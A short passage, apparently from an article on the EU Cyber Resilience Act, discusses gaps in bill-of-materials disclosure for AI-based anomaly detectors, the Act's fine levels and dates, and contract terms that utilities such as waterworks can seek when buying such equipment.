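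The bill of materials is less helpful. The Act requires a list of software components and does not mention training data. The manufacturer must show the list to the authorities on a justified request, but can choose whether to give it to customers. A waterworks could therefore buy a compliant detector and be unable to find out whose records it was trained on.

Breaches of the main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act's article on fines does not apply until 11 December 2027. Products placed on the market before that date are exempt from the security requirements unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, and industrial equipment often stays in service for decades. A plant that buys a detector in 2026 or 2027 should therefore have a contract that requires signed updates and a bill of materials covering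 training data, and that gives the plant the right to refuse automatic updates.
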